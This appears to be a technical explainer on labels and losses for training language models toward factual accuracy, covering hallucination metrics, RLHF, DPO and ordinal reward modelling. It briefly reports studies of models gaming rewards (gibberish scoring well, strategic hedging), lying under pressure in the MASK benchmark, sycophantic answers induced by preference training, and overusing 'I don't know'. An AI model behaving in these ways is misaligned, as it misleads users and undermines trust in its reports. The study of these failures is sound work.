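# Training Language Models for Factual Accuracy: Binary, Graded and Ranked Truth Labels

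## How language models are trained and tested for factual accuracy

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to each answer it could write, and the user sees one answer sampled from those probabilities. Training for factual accuracy is meant to shift probability from false answers to true ones. To do this, developers need labels that mark an answer as right or wrong, score its accuracy, or rank it against another answer.

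### Pretraining and the shared training objective

The model builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $n$ tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for a system that chooses actions, which here are answers.

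In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to match the distribution of text in a very large corpus. Nothing in that objective mentions truth. A true sentence gains probability only because it, or something like it, turns up in the corpus. One might hope that a corpus without errors would produce a model without errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that it generally would not. They set up a yes/no test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and they use the model as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement more than a threshold probability. The model's rate of false output then has a floor:

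$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the model misjudges in the "is it valid" test, $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after pretraining. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is close to zero, and no pattern in the data helps with a date the corpus never mentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, the theory predicts that the model will give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound only because its δ is large. Its probabilities are very different from those in the corpus, so it has failed at the pretraining task.

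The bound applies to the pretrained model. Later training can change the model's behaviour, but not always enough to prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Later training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them, still by predicting tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't grade the model's own answers. In the next stage, each answer $y$ that the model gives to a prompt $x$ receives a reward, a number $r(x,y)$ that training tries to raise. The reward may come from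 a verifier, which is a program or model that checks the answer against a reference answer or retrieved documents, or from a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt and trained a reward model on the rankings.

Raising the reward alone is risky, because the policy can find answers that score well for bad reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the usual remedy: subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The objective is then

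$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\,(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree. An answer to which the reference model gives 1% and the policy 50% contributes a log ratio of about 3.9, so the policy pays 3.9β whenever it gives that answer.

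Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made early use of this penalty on language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and gave two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model learned from, because the reward model is reliable only on such text. It also keeps the writing coherent. In one of their tasks, the reward was a classifier's score for how positive a passage sounded, and a policy could score well with gibberish.

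The objective has a known best solution. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the ideal policy is the reference model with every answer reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The ideal policy is right about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 0.5. Two answers with equal reward keep the same relative probability they had in the reference model, so training can favor one answer over another only if the label gives them different rewards.

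In practice β can be far smaller. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.003 for one with 4 billion. Under the formula, those values would eliminate nearly every wrong answer to any question the model sometimes gets right. Real training stops well short of that ideal, and Chen and colleagues deliberately halted it if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. Common methods in this field use labels differently. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes ranked pairs, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares the rewards of several newly generated answers to the same prompt.

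### Accuracy, honesty and faithfulness

A statement is factually accurate if it matches the world. It is honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the two properties as implications, with "truthful" for the first:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \qquad \text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

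A model can be honest and still wrong if it holds a mistaken belief. Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI, partly because no one can reliably determine a model's beliefs, and partly because a system that benefits from a falsehood could satisfy a rule of honesty alone by coming to believe the falsehood. Ouyang and colleagues judged that they could not infer InstructGPT's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

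*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's belief indirectly, as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and checks whether its answer changes. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). "Belief" here means little more than a stable answer, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Still, the result is good reason not to treat a gain in accuracy as a gain in honesty. Labels that compare answers with the facts reward accuracy, but they may not make a model more honest.

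Faithfulness is agreement with a document the user supplies. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is faithful but inaccurate. Ouyang and colleagues measured faithfulness on tasks like summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input. They report that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues follow a common division, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt and an extrinsic one has no support in the training data. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, separates extrinsic hallucination from factuality, since a model can repeat its training data correctly and still be wrong because the facts have changed. Most experiments on truth labels check answers against reference answers, Wikipedia or web search, so they measure factual accuracy.

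### Testing short answers

The simplest test uses questions with one indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 such questions. A grading model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect, because the hedge does not cancel the false claim. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

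Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed wrong reference answers and near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when a Colombian municipality was founded) and kept the three grades. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on model memory, still uses these grades.

Three rates follow from the grades. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the share it does not attempt. The third, the hallucination rate, has no single definition. Chen and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of all questions. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists among the tests in the company's model index, works differently. According to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post, its rate covers only the questions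 a model failed to get right, and gives the share of those on which the model answered anyway. The choice matters a great deal, as a few of the 2024 SimpleQA results show (the last column is computed from the others):

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 50.8% |
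| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 20.7% |

Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate by either definition but answers very few questions correctly, so the rate means little without the accuracy. Wei and colleagues therefore also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. GPT-4o scores 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0, which is close for two models that differ so much in how often they answer incorrectly.

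These models are long out of date. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the blog's account of the metric still applies to the current version, a model with 45% accuracy and a 4.2% hallucination rate would be wrong on only about 2.3% of all questions.

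### Testing long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, and a single grade for the whole text loses most of the information about which are true. Grading each sentence separately does not solve the problem, since *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

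Their measure works on smaller units. They prompted models for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each. Annotators then checked every fact against English Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$ and $C$ is the knowledge source, the score of one answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

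This is claim precision, and a model's FActScore is its average over the prompts the model answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, not counting the 14.2% of prompts it declined to answer. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge each fact. Its estimates came within 2% of the human scores. For long answers, the hallucination rate is usually one minus claim precision, which is how Chen and colleagues define it.

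Two features of FActScore limit it. It treats every statement as checkable, which suits biographies better than most writing, and it ignores how much an answer tells the reader. VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, addresses both. It proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences for context, and extracts only verifiable claims. It skips advice, opinion and fiction.
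2. Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results.
3. A language model judges whether those results support the claim. Contradicted and inconclusive claims both count as unsupported.

Because the last step merges contradicted and inconclusive claims, an "unsupported" claim is often one that nobody could confirm rather than one known to be false. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest.

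With $S$ supported claims out of $T$ extracted, VeriScore computes

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{S}{K}\Big), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and sets $F_1@K$ to zero when $S = 0$. $P$ is claim precision again. $R_K$, recall at K, rewards supported detail up to a target of $K$ claims, and $F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of the two. The formula comes from an earlier metric, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). No fact about the world fixes $K$. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that models produce in the domain, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, fix it at 20 for biographies and 19 for general fact-seeking instructions.

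Take a biography with 10 claims, of which the evidence supports 7. Its claim precision is 0.7 and its hallucination rate 0.3. If $K$ is 14, recall is 7/14 = 0.5, and $F_1@14$ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.2, or about 0.58. Here it stands beside a cautious biography and an expansive one of the same person:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Claim precision | Recall at 14 | F1 at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
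| Cautious | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Middling | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Expansive | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Claim precision ranks the cautious biography first and the expansive one last, and F1 reverses the order. If each whole text is marked strictly right or wrong, only the cautious biography passes and the other two fail equally, though one contains three unsupported claims and the other eight. To train on these texts, a developer has to turn them into rewards, and the policy will move towards whichever biography earns the highest reward. The question for training is therefore how the model changes when answers are marked right or wrong, scored by how right they are, or ranked against each other.

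## What binary, three-way, graded and ranked labels say about an answer

Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911. Suppose a user asks a model for the year, and the model gives one of five answers:

- **Plain:** "In 1911."
- **Hedged:** "I think it was 1911, but I'm not sure."
- **Biography:** four sentences with ten claims. Nine are true, including the year of the prize, but the text puts Curie's birth in Kraków instead of Warsaw.
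- **Abstaining:** "I don't know."
- **False:** "In 1935." Curie died in 1934. It was her daughter Irène who won a Nobel Prize in 1935.

A binary label has two values. In the usual version, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) set out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0. A three-way label keeps abstention apart from error. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) writes it as a reward, with λ as the price of an error:

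$$R_\lambda = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the answer is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

A graded label, such as claim precision, gives an answer's accuracy as a number or an ordered category. A ranked label, written $y_1 \succ y_2$, records that the first of two answers is better but not how much better.

| Answer | Binary | Three-way | Graded (claim precision) | Ranked |
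|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | correct | correct | 1.0 | 1st |
| Hedged | correct | correct | 1.0 | 2nd |
| Biography | incorrect | incorrect | 0.9 | 3rd |
| Abstaining | incorrect | abstained | undefined (no claims) | 4th |
| False | incorrect | incorrect | 0.0 | 5th |

The binary and three-way columns use a strict rule that fails the whole text for one false claim. A grader that looked only for the year would pass the biography. A labeler who cares about accuracy might give this ranking, but one who likes detail could reasonably put the biography first.

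Under the binary label, the biography, the abstention and the false answer are equally bad, and the two correct answers are equally good. A reward based only on correctness also treats hedged and confident errors alike. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on models that answer from retrieved documents, found wrong answers at many levels of model confidence, including plenty above 0.8. The three-way label separates the abstention from the biography and the false answer, but makes no other distinction that the binary label misses. Claim precision separates the biography from the false answer but is undefined for "I don't know", so a developer who wants to train on it must choose a value for that response.

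Only the ranking separates all five answers. But the step from third to fourth looks the same as the step from fourth to fifth, and a ranking has no zero, so if the model had offered only "1935" and "1936", one of them would still come first. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when comparing two poems. To have labelers rank answers by truth, developers must give them a standard of correctness, because the ranking format doesn't include one.

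### Degrees of truth, nearness, confidence and quality

A graded label can measure the share of an answer's claims that are true, how close the answer is to the truth, or how confident the labeler is that it is right. Suppose a sixth answer gives 1912, which is off by one year. Its only claim is false, so the share that is true is 0, but a grade for closeness would put it far above an answer of 1935. A labeler with an encyclopedia open is sure that it is wrong. Without the encyclopedia, the same labeler might think it 40% likely to be right, and that 40% would describe the labeler's knowledge rather than the answer.

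Averaging the votes of many labelers gives a number of this last kind, which is easy to misread as a degree of truth. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose defining "slightly better" for labelers as 75% of people preferring the first answer. A 75–25 split could equally mean that one answer is a little more accurate or that the other contains a serious error that a quarter of people miss.

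Graded labels can also measure overall quality, which is different from accuracy. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. One of the largest values in their examples, 6.34 on their scale, was for replacing a spreadsheet error code with a proper list of data structures. The error code made no claims, so it wasn't false. A low value, 0.13, separated two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family, and labelers preferred the more formal and informative one. These values are graded labels of usefulness, so a model trained on them could improve without becoming more accurate.

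### Labeling answers, sentences or claims

Claim precision is a graded label built from binary ones. If each true claim gets 1 and each false claim gets 0, claim precision is the average of those labels, and the strict binary label for the whole answer is their product. For the biography, the average is 0.9 and the product is 0. Labeling sentences instead of claims gives an average of 0.75, because one of the four sentences contains the error. A method that one paper calls binary and a method that another paper calls graded may therefore use the same judgments and differ only in how they combine them.

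The average doesn't show which of the ten claims was false. Goldberg (2023), in his notes *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes how this makes training difficult, because the model writes a long sequence of tokens and gets one score at the end, with nothing to show which parts were good. The average also gives every claim the same weight. The wrong birthplace for Curie lowers the biography's score by 0.1, and a wrong prize year would lower it by the same amount, even though the user asked for the year.

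### What conversions lose

A developer who has grades can turn them into ranks or binary labels. Four answers with claim precision 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.0 would rank first to fourth, but so would four answers with 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the answers are or whether even the best one is good.

A threshold of 0.8 turns the same grades into 1, 1, 0 and 0. These binary labels keep a fixed standard but lose the order within each group, so the developer could recover only four of the six pairwise rankings from them. The ranking alone, however, wouldn't show which answers had passed. The binary labels also depend on the threshold, since only the first answer passes at 0.95.

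Developers do discard information in this way. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", but merged the top two for training and dropped the rest. They compared reward models trained on two, three and five levels and on exact preference probabilities. Finer labels gave more accurate reward models, both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data, and adding some ties also helped.

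Asking people to compare two things directly can be more accurate than collecting grades and converting them into comparisons later. People who compare don't seem to score each thing in their heads and then subtract. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to 100 people each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some gave a number for each item, and others chose the larger of two. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparison had the lower error and took less time on every task. For distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time and took 84 seconds, while those who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time and took 305 seconds. For advertising taglines, the error rates were much closer, at 29% for comparing and 31% for giving numbers, and "error" there meant disagreement because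 there was no true answer.

Comparisons can be less noisy than scores and still be the worse choice, because each contains at most one bit. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah and colleagues modeled $n$ judgments spread evenly over $d$ items. With scores whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the worst-case squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. With comparisons, the bounds on the error also shrink in proportion to $d/n$. More labels therefore reduce the error at the same rate in both formats, and the better choice depends on how noisy each format is and how far apart the items are. Comparisons are better if $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scores are better if $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in comparisons and the factors $b_u$ and $b_\ell$ depend only on that noise and the range of quality. Between these limits, the theory doesn't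 determine which is better. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

### Schulman's argument about rankings

In a lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued that rankings lack something a model needs to become truthful. Berkeley Talks released the lecture as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

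The news site The Decoder reports Schulman's example of training data that ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and supply the answer "Solo". Imitating that answer teaches a model to state a fact it has learned, or, if it hasn't learned the fact, to answer anyway. The people who write the examples can't tell whether the model has learned the fact, so imitation can teach it to express doubt but not when to do so. Reinforcement learning can, in principle, teach it when, because the model tries its own answers and, as Goldberg explains, made-up ones score badly in the long run.

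For this to work, the reward has to set the boundary between answering and hedging. According to The Decoder, Schulman objected that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but did not effectively indicate how much better or more correct it was.

Zhang et al. (2025), in a survey of hallucination, reproduce an example of the rewards Schulman had in mind. A confident correct answer earns 1 and a hedged correct one 0.5. An uninformative answer such as "I don't know" earns 0. A hedged wrong answer earns −2 and a confident wrong one −4. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected rewards are

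$$\text{confident: } p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4 \qquad\qquad \text{hedged: } 0.5p - 2(1-p) = 2.5p - 2$$

The expected reward for hedging is exactly half that for answering confidently, and both reach zero at $p = 0.8$. Above 80% the model does best to answer confidently, and below it to say "I don't know". Hedging is never strictly the best choice with these rewards. If the reward for a hedged wrong answer changes from −2 to −1, the ranking of the five outcomes stays the same, but hedging becomes the best choice whenever $p$ is between about 67% and 86%. So the order of the outcomes doesn't determine when a model should hedge, and to that extent Schulman was right.

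He was on weaker ground if he meant that rankings can never reveal the size of a difference. The standard Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, assumes that labelers are noisy and that the better answer wins more often when the gap in reward is larger:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

The gap is about 1.1 if one answer wins 75% of many comparisons, and about 2.9 if it wins 95%. Liu and colleagues prove that coarse and fine labels give the same expected loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as long as the labels on each scale are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first answer, binary votes average 0.8. Three-level labels also average 0.8 if 60% of people say "better" (scored 1) and 40% say "same" (scored 0.5). Finer labels help because data is limited.

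Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets compare each pair of answers only once. A reward model therefore has to infer how strong each preference is by generalizing from other pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds other evidence of strength, such as how quickly a labeler decided, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. It ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as one labeler's choices, because some people are faster than others. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched a standard reward model while using 61–83% as much data.

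Even with repeated comparisons, win rates would still measure how reliably people can tell two answers apart, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same value. They also prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the best model from those available. The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed preference, so it doesn't by itself rule out learning from noise in people's choices, but the spelling example shows that this noise doesn't capture how much an improvement matters. When they tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training improved some prompts at the expense of others, without any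 information about which mattered more.

Asking people directly how strongly they prefer one answer seems feasible. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. Training on the prices cut the error in predicting held-out prices by 56% compared with training on the choices. The test somewhat favored training on prices, since the other method used only choices, but it shows that the prices contained a consistent signal.

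Rankings can recover a scale, but that scale measures how often people agree. When a model should hedge depends on how harmful a confident error is relative to the benefit of a confident correct answer, and someone has to specify that separately.

### The case for each kind of label

Binary labels are easiest to justify when a question has one indisputable answer. A verifier can then mark any number of answers with little effort, labelers have little to disagree about, and the model gains nothing from style. However, binary labels lose information and encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that abstention scores zero under 0/1 marking, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score.

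Three-way labels need the same reference answers plus a way to recognize abstentions, so they take little extra work to produce. With λ = 1, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. But the developer has to choose λ, and the model might learn to overuse "I don't know", as Goldberg warned in 2023.

The main argument for grading long answers is that a grade distinguishes a text with one error in ten claims from a fabrication. Grading takes more work, though, and two labelers can disagree about what the claims are or which of them are true. Scores also create their own opportunities for gaming. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained models to caption images with a reward based on individual claims, and penalized captions that hedged systematically to get a favorable judgment. Each hedge beyond a free allowance multiplies the reward by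 about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it to about 61% of its original value. Such a penalty can't easily distinguish evasive hedges from those that express honest doubt.

Rankings are quick to collect and, in Shah and colleagues' experiments, less noisy than scores. They also work where no reference answer exists. Using them to train for factual accuracy assumes that labelers can tell which answer is more accurate, whereas Shah's tasks mostly asked for things people could see, hear or estimate. Mitchell (2023), in the guest lecture *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, argues that deciding whether a response is accurate is much harder than deciding whether one likes it, so human preferences encourage truth only weakly. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models an evaluator who has only partial information and rewards whichever of two systems seems better informed. This gives the systems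 an incentive to give safe answers that the evaluator will find plausible, which the paper interprets as a form of sycophancy. Developers can avoid relying on human taste by having an automatic fact-checker rank the answers, but if it ranks them by claim precision, it has already graded each answer, and the ranking discards how far apart the grades are.

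## How each kind of label enters the training objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, so a label can affect the model only through the loss. The standard loss for ranked answers depends on which answer was ranked higher, but not on how accurate either answer was. Other losses include the size of the gap between the two answers, or use binary marks and graded scores for single answers.

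### From a ranking to a reward model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Lambert derives this in *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, starting from positive strengths $p_A$ and $p_B$, where A wins with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets a neural network output any number $r$ as the reward.

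To build a reward model, a developer adds a layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for a whole answer. Training then looks for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. Maximizing a probability is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, so the loss for a prompt $x$ with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

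The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

When a reward model is trained on ranked pairs of answers, the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward from such a model therefore has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and a reward of 4 doesn't by itself mean that an answer is accurate.

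### Deriving DPO

Normally the reward model then scores new answers while the policy trains. DPO skips the reward model. Its derivation starts from the ideal policy under the KL penalty, now with the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it exactly in practice. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it in three steps:

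1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
2. Subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels.
3. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, and replace the unknown $\pi^{*}$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$.

The result is

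$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\,(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the policy's implicit reward for an answer. It is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers start with a probability of 10%. If training raises the winner to 20% and lowers the loser to 5%, the implicit rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.63. With a small β, the policy can move far from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

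The gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the parameters, is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor in front of it scales this update and equals the probability, according to the policy's implicit rewards, that the loser would be preferred. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 for pairs that the policy has in the wrong order, and approaches 0 once the policy separates the two answers clearly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this factor.

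### Restoring the size of the gap

DPO uses labels that record which of two answers is better, but not by how much. Suppose a fact-checker counts the true claims in two pairs of biographies, where each biography has ten claims. The counts are 9 and 8 in the first pair, and 10 and 0 in the second. Both pairs get the same label, which is that the first biography is better. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so each pair has a loss of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.5. Later, the weights depend on how far the policy has already separated the two answers, but still not on the counts.

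A margin is the simplest way to put the counts back. Meta used one for Llama 2, subtracting a number $m$ from the reward gap, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Setting $m$ to 0.3 per claim of difference gives the pairs margins of 0.3 and 3. With equal rewards, their losses are now 0.85 and 3.05, and their weights are 0.57 and 0.95. The second pair's weight falls to 0.5 only when its reward gap reaches 3. The choice of 0.3 is arbitrary, and training can be sensitive to such choices. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

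*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$. This has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference several times, so the model learns more from the pair, but it doesn't set a minimum reward gap. Apple researchers used a third method, which replaces the certain label "A won" with a probability $p$, from 0.65 for the weakest preferences to 0.95 for the strongest. The loss is then lowest when $\sigma$ of the reward gap equals $p$, which happens at a gap of 0.62 for the weakest preferences and 2.94 for the strongest.

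All three methods need a person to choose the numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Let $s$ be the reward gap between the two answers. The model learns cut-offs $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, which divide the possible gaps into levels:

$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - s)$$
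$$P(\text{better}) = \sigma(\zeta_3 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_2 - s)$$
$$P(\text{much better}) = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_3 - s)$$

Gaps near zero count as ties, and negative gaps use the same cut-offs with the sign reversed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the level that the labeler chose. With illustrative cut-offs of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the two pairs of biographies would have these losses:

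| Pair | Label | Plain loss, gap 1 | Plain loss, gap 5 | Ordinal loss, gap 1 | Ordinal loss, gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 true claims | slightly better | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 4.00 |
| 10 and 0 true claims | much better | 0.31 | 0.01 | 2.13 | 0.13 |

As the reward gap grows, the plain loss falls for both pairs, but the ordinal loss falls only for the second. The ordinal loss therefore penalizes a reward model for assigning too large a gap to responses that differ by one claim.

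Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences with seven levels of strength and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 433 errors when trained with the plain loss and 282 with the ordinal loss, a reduction of 35%. The average margin of an error, meaning how far the losing answer's reward exceeded the winner's, fell from 3.827 to 0.501. Some of this fall in margins may come from a smaller scale of rewards, which doesn't affect the error count. The ordinal model could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards and cut-offs together, so Afsharrad and colleagues added a penalty on the cut-offs. This penalty also keeps the rewards small, and the plain model was trained without it.

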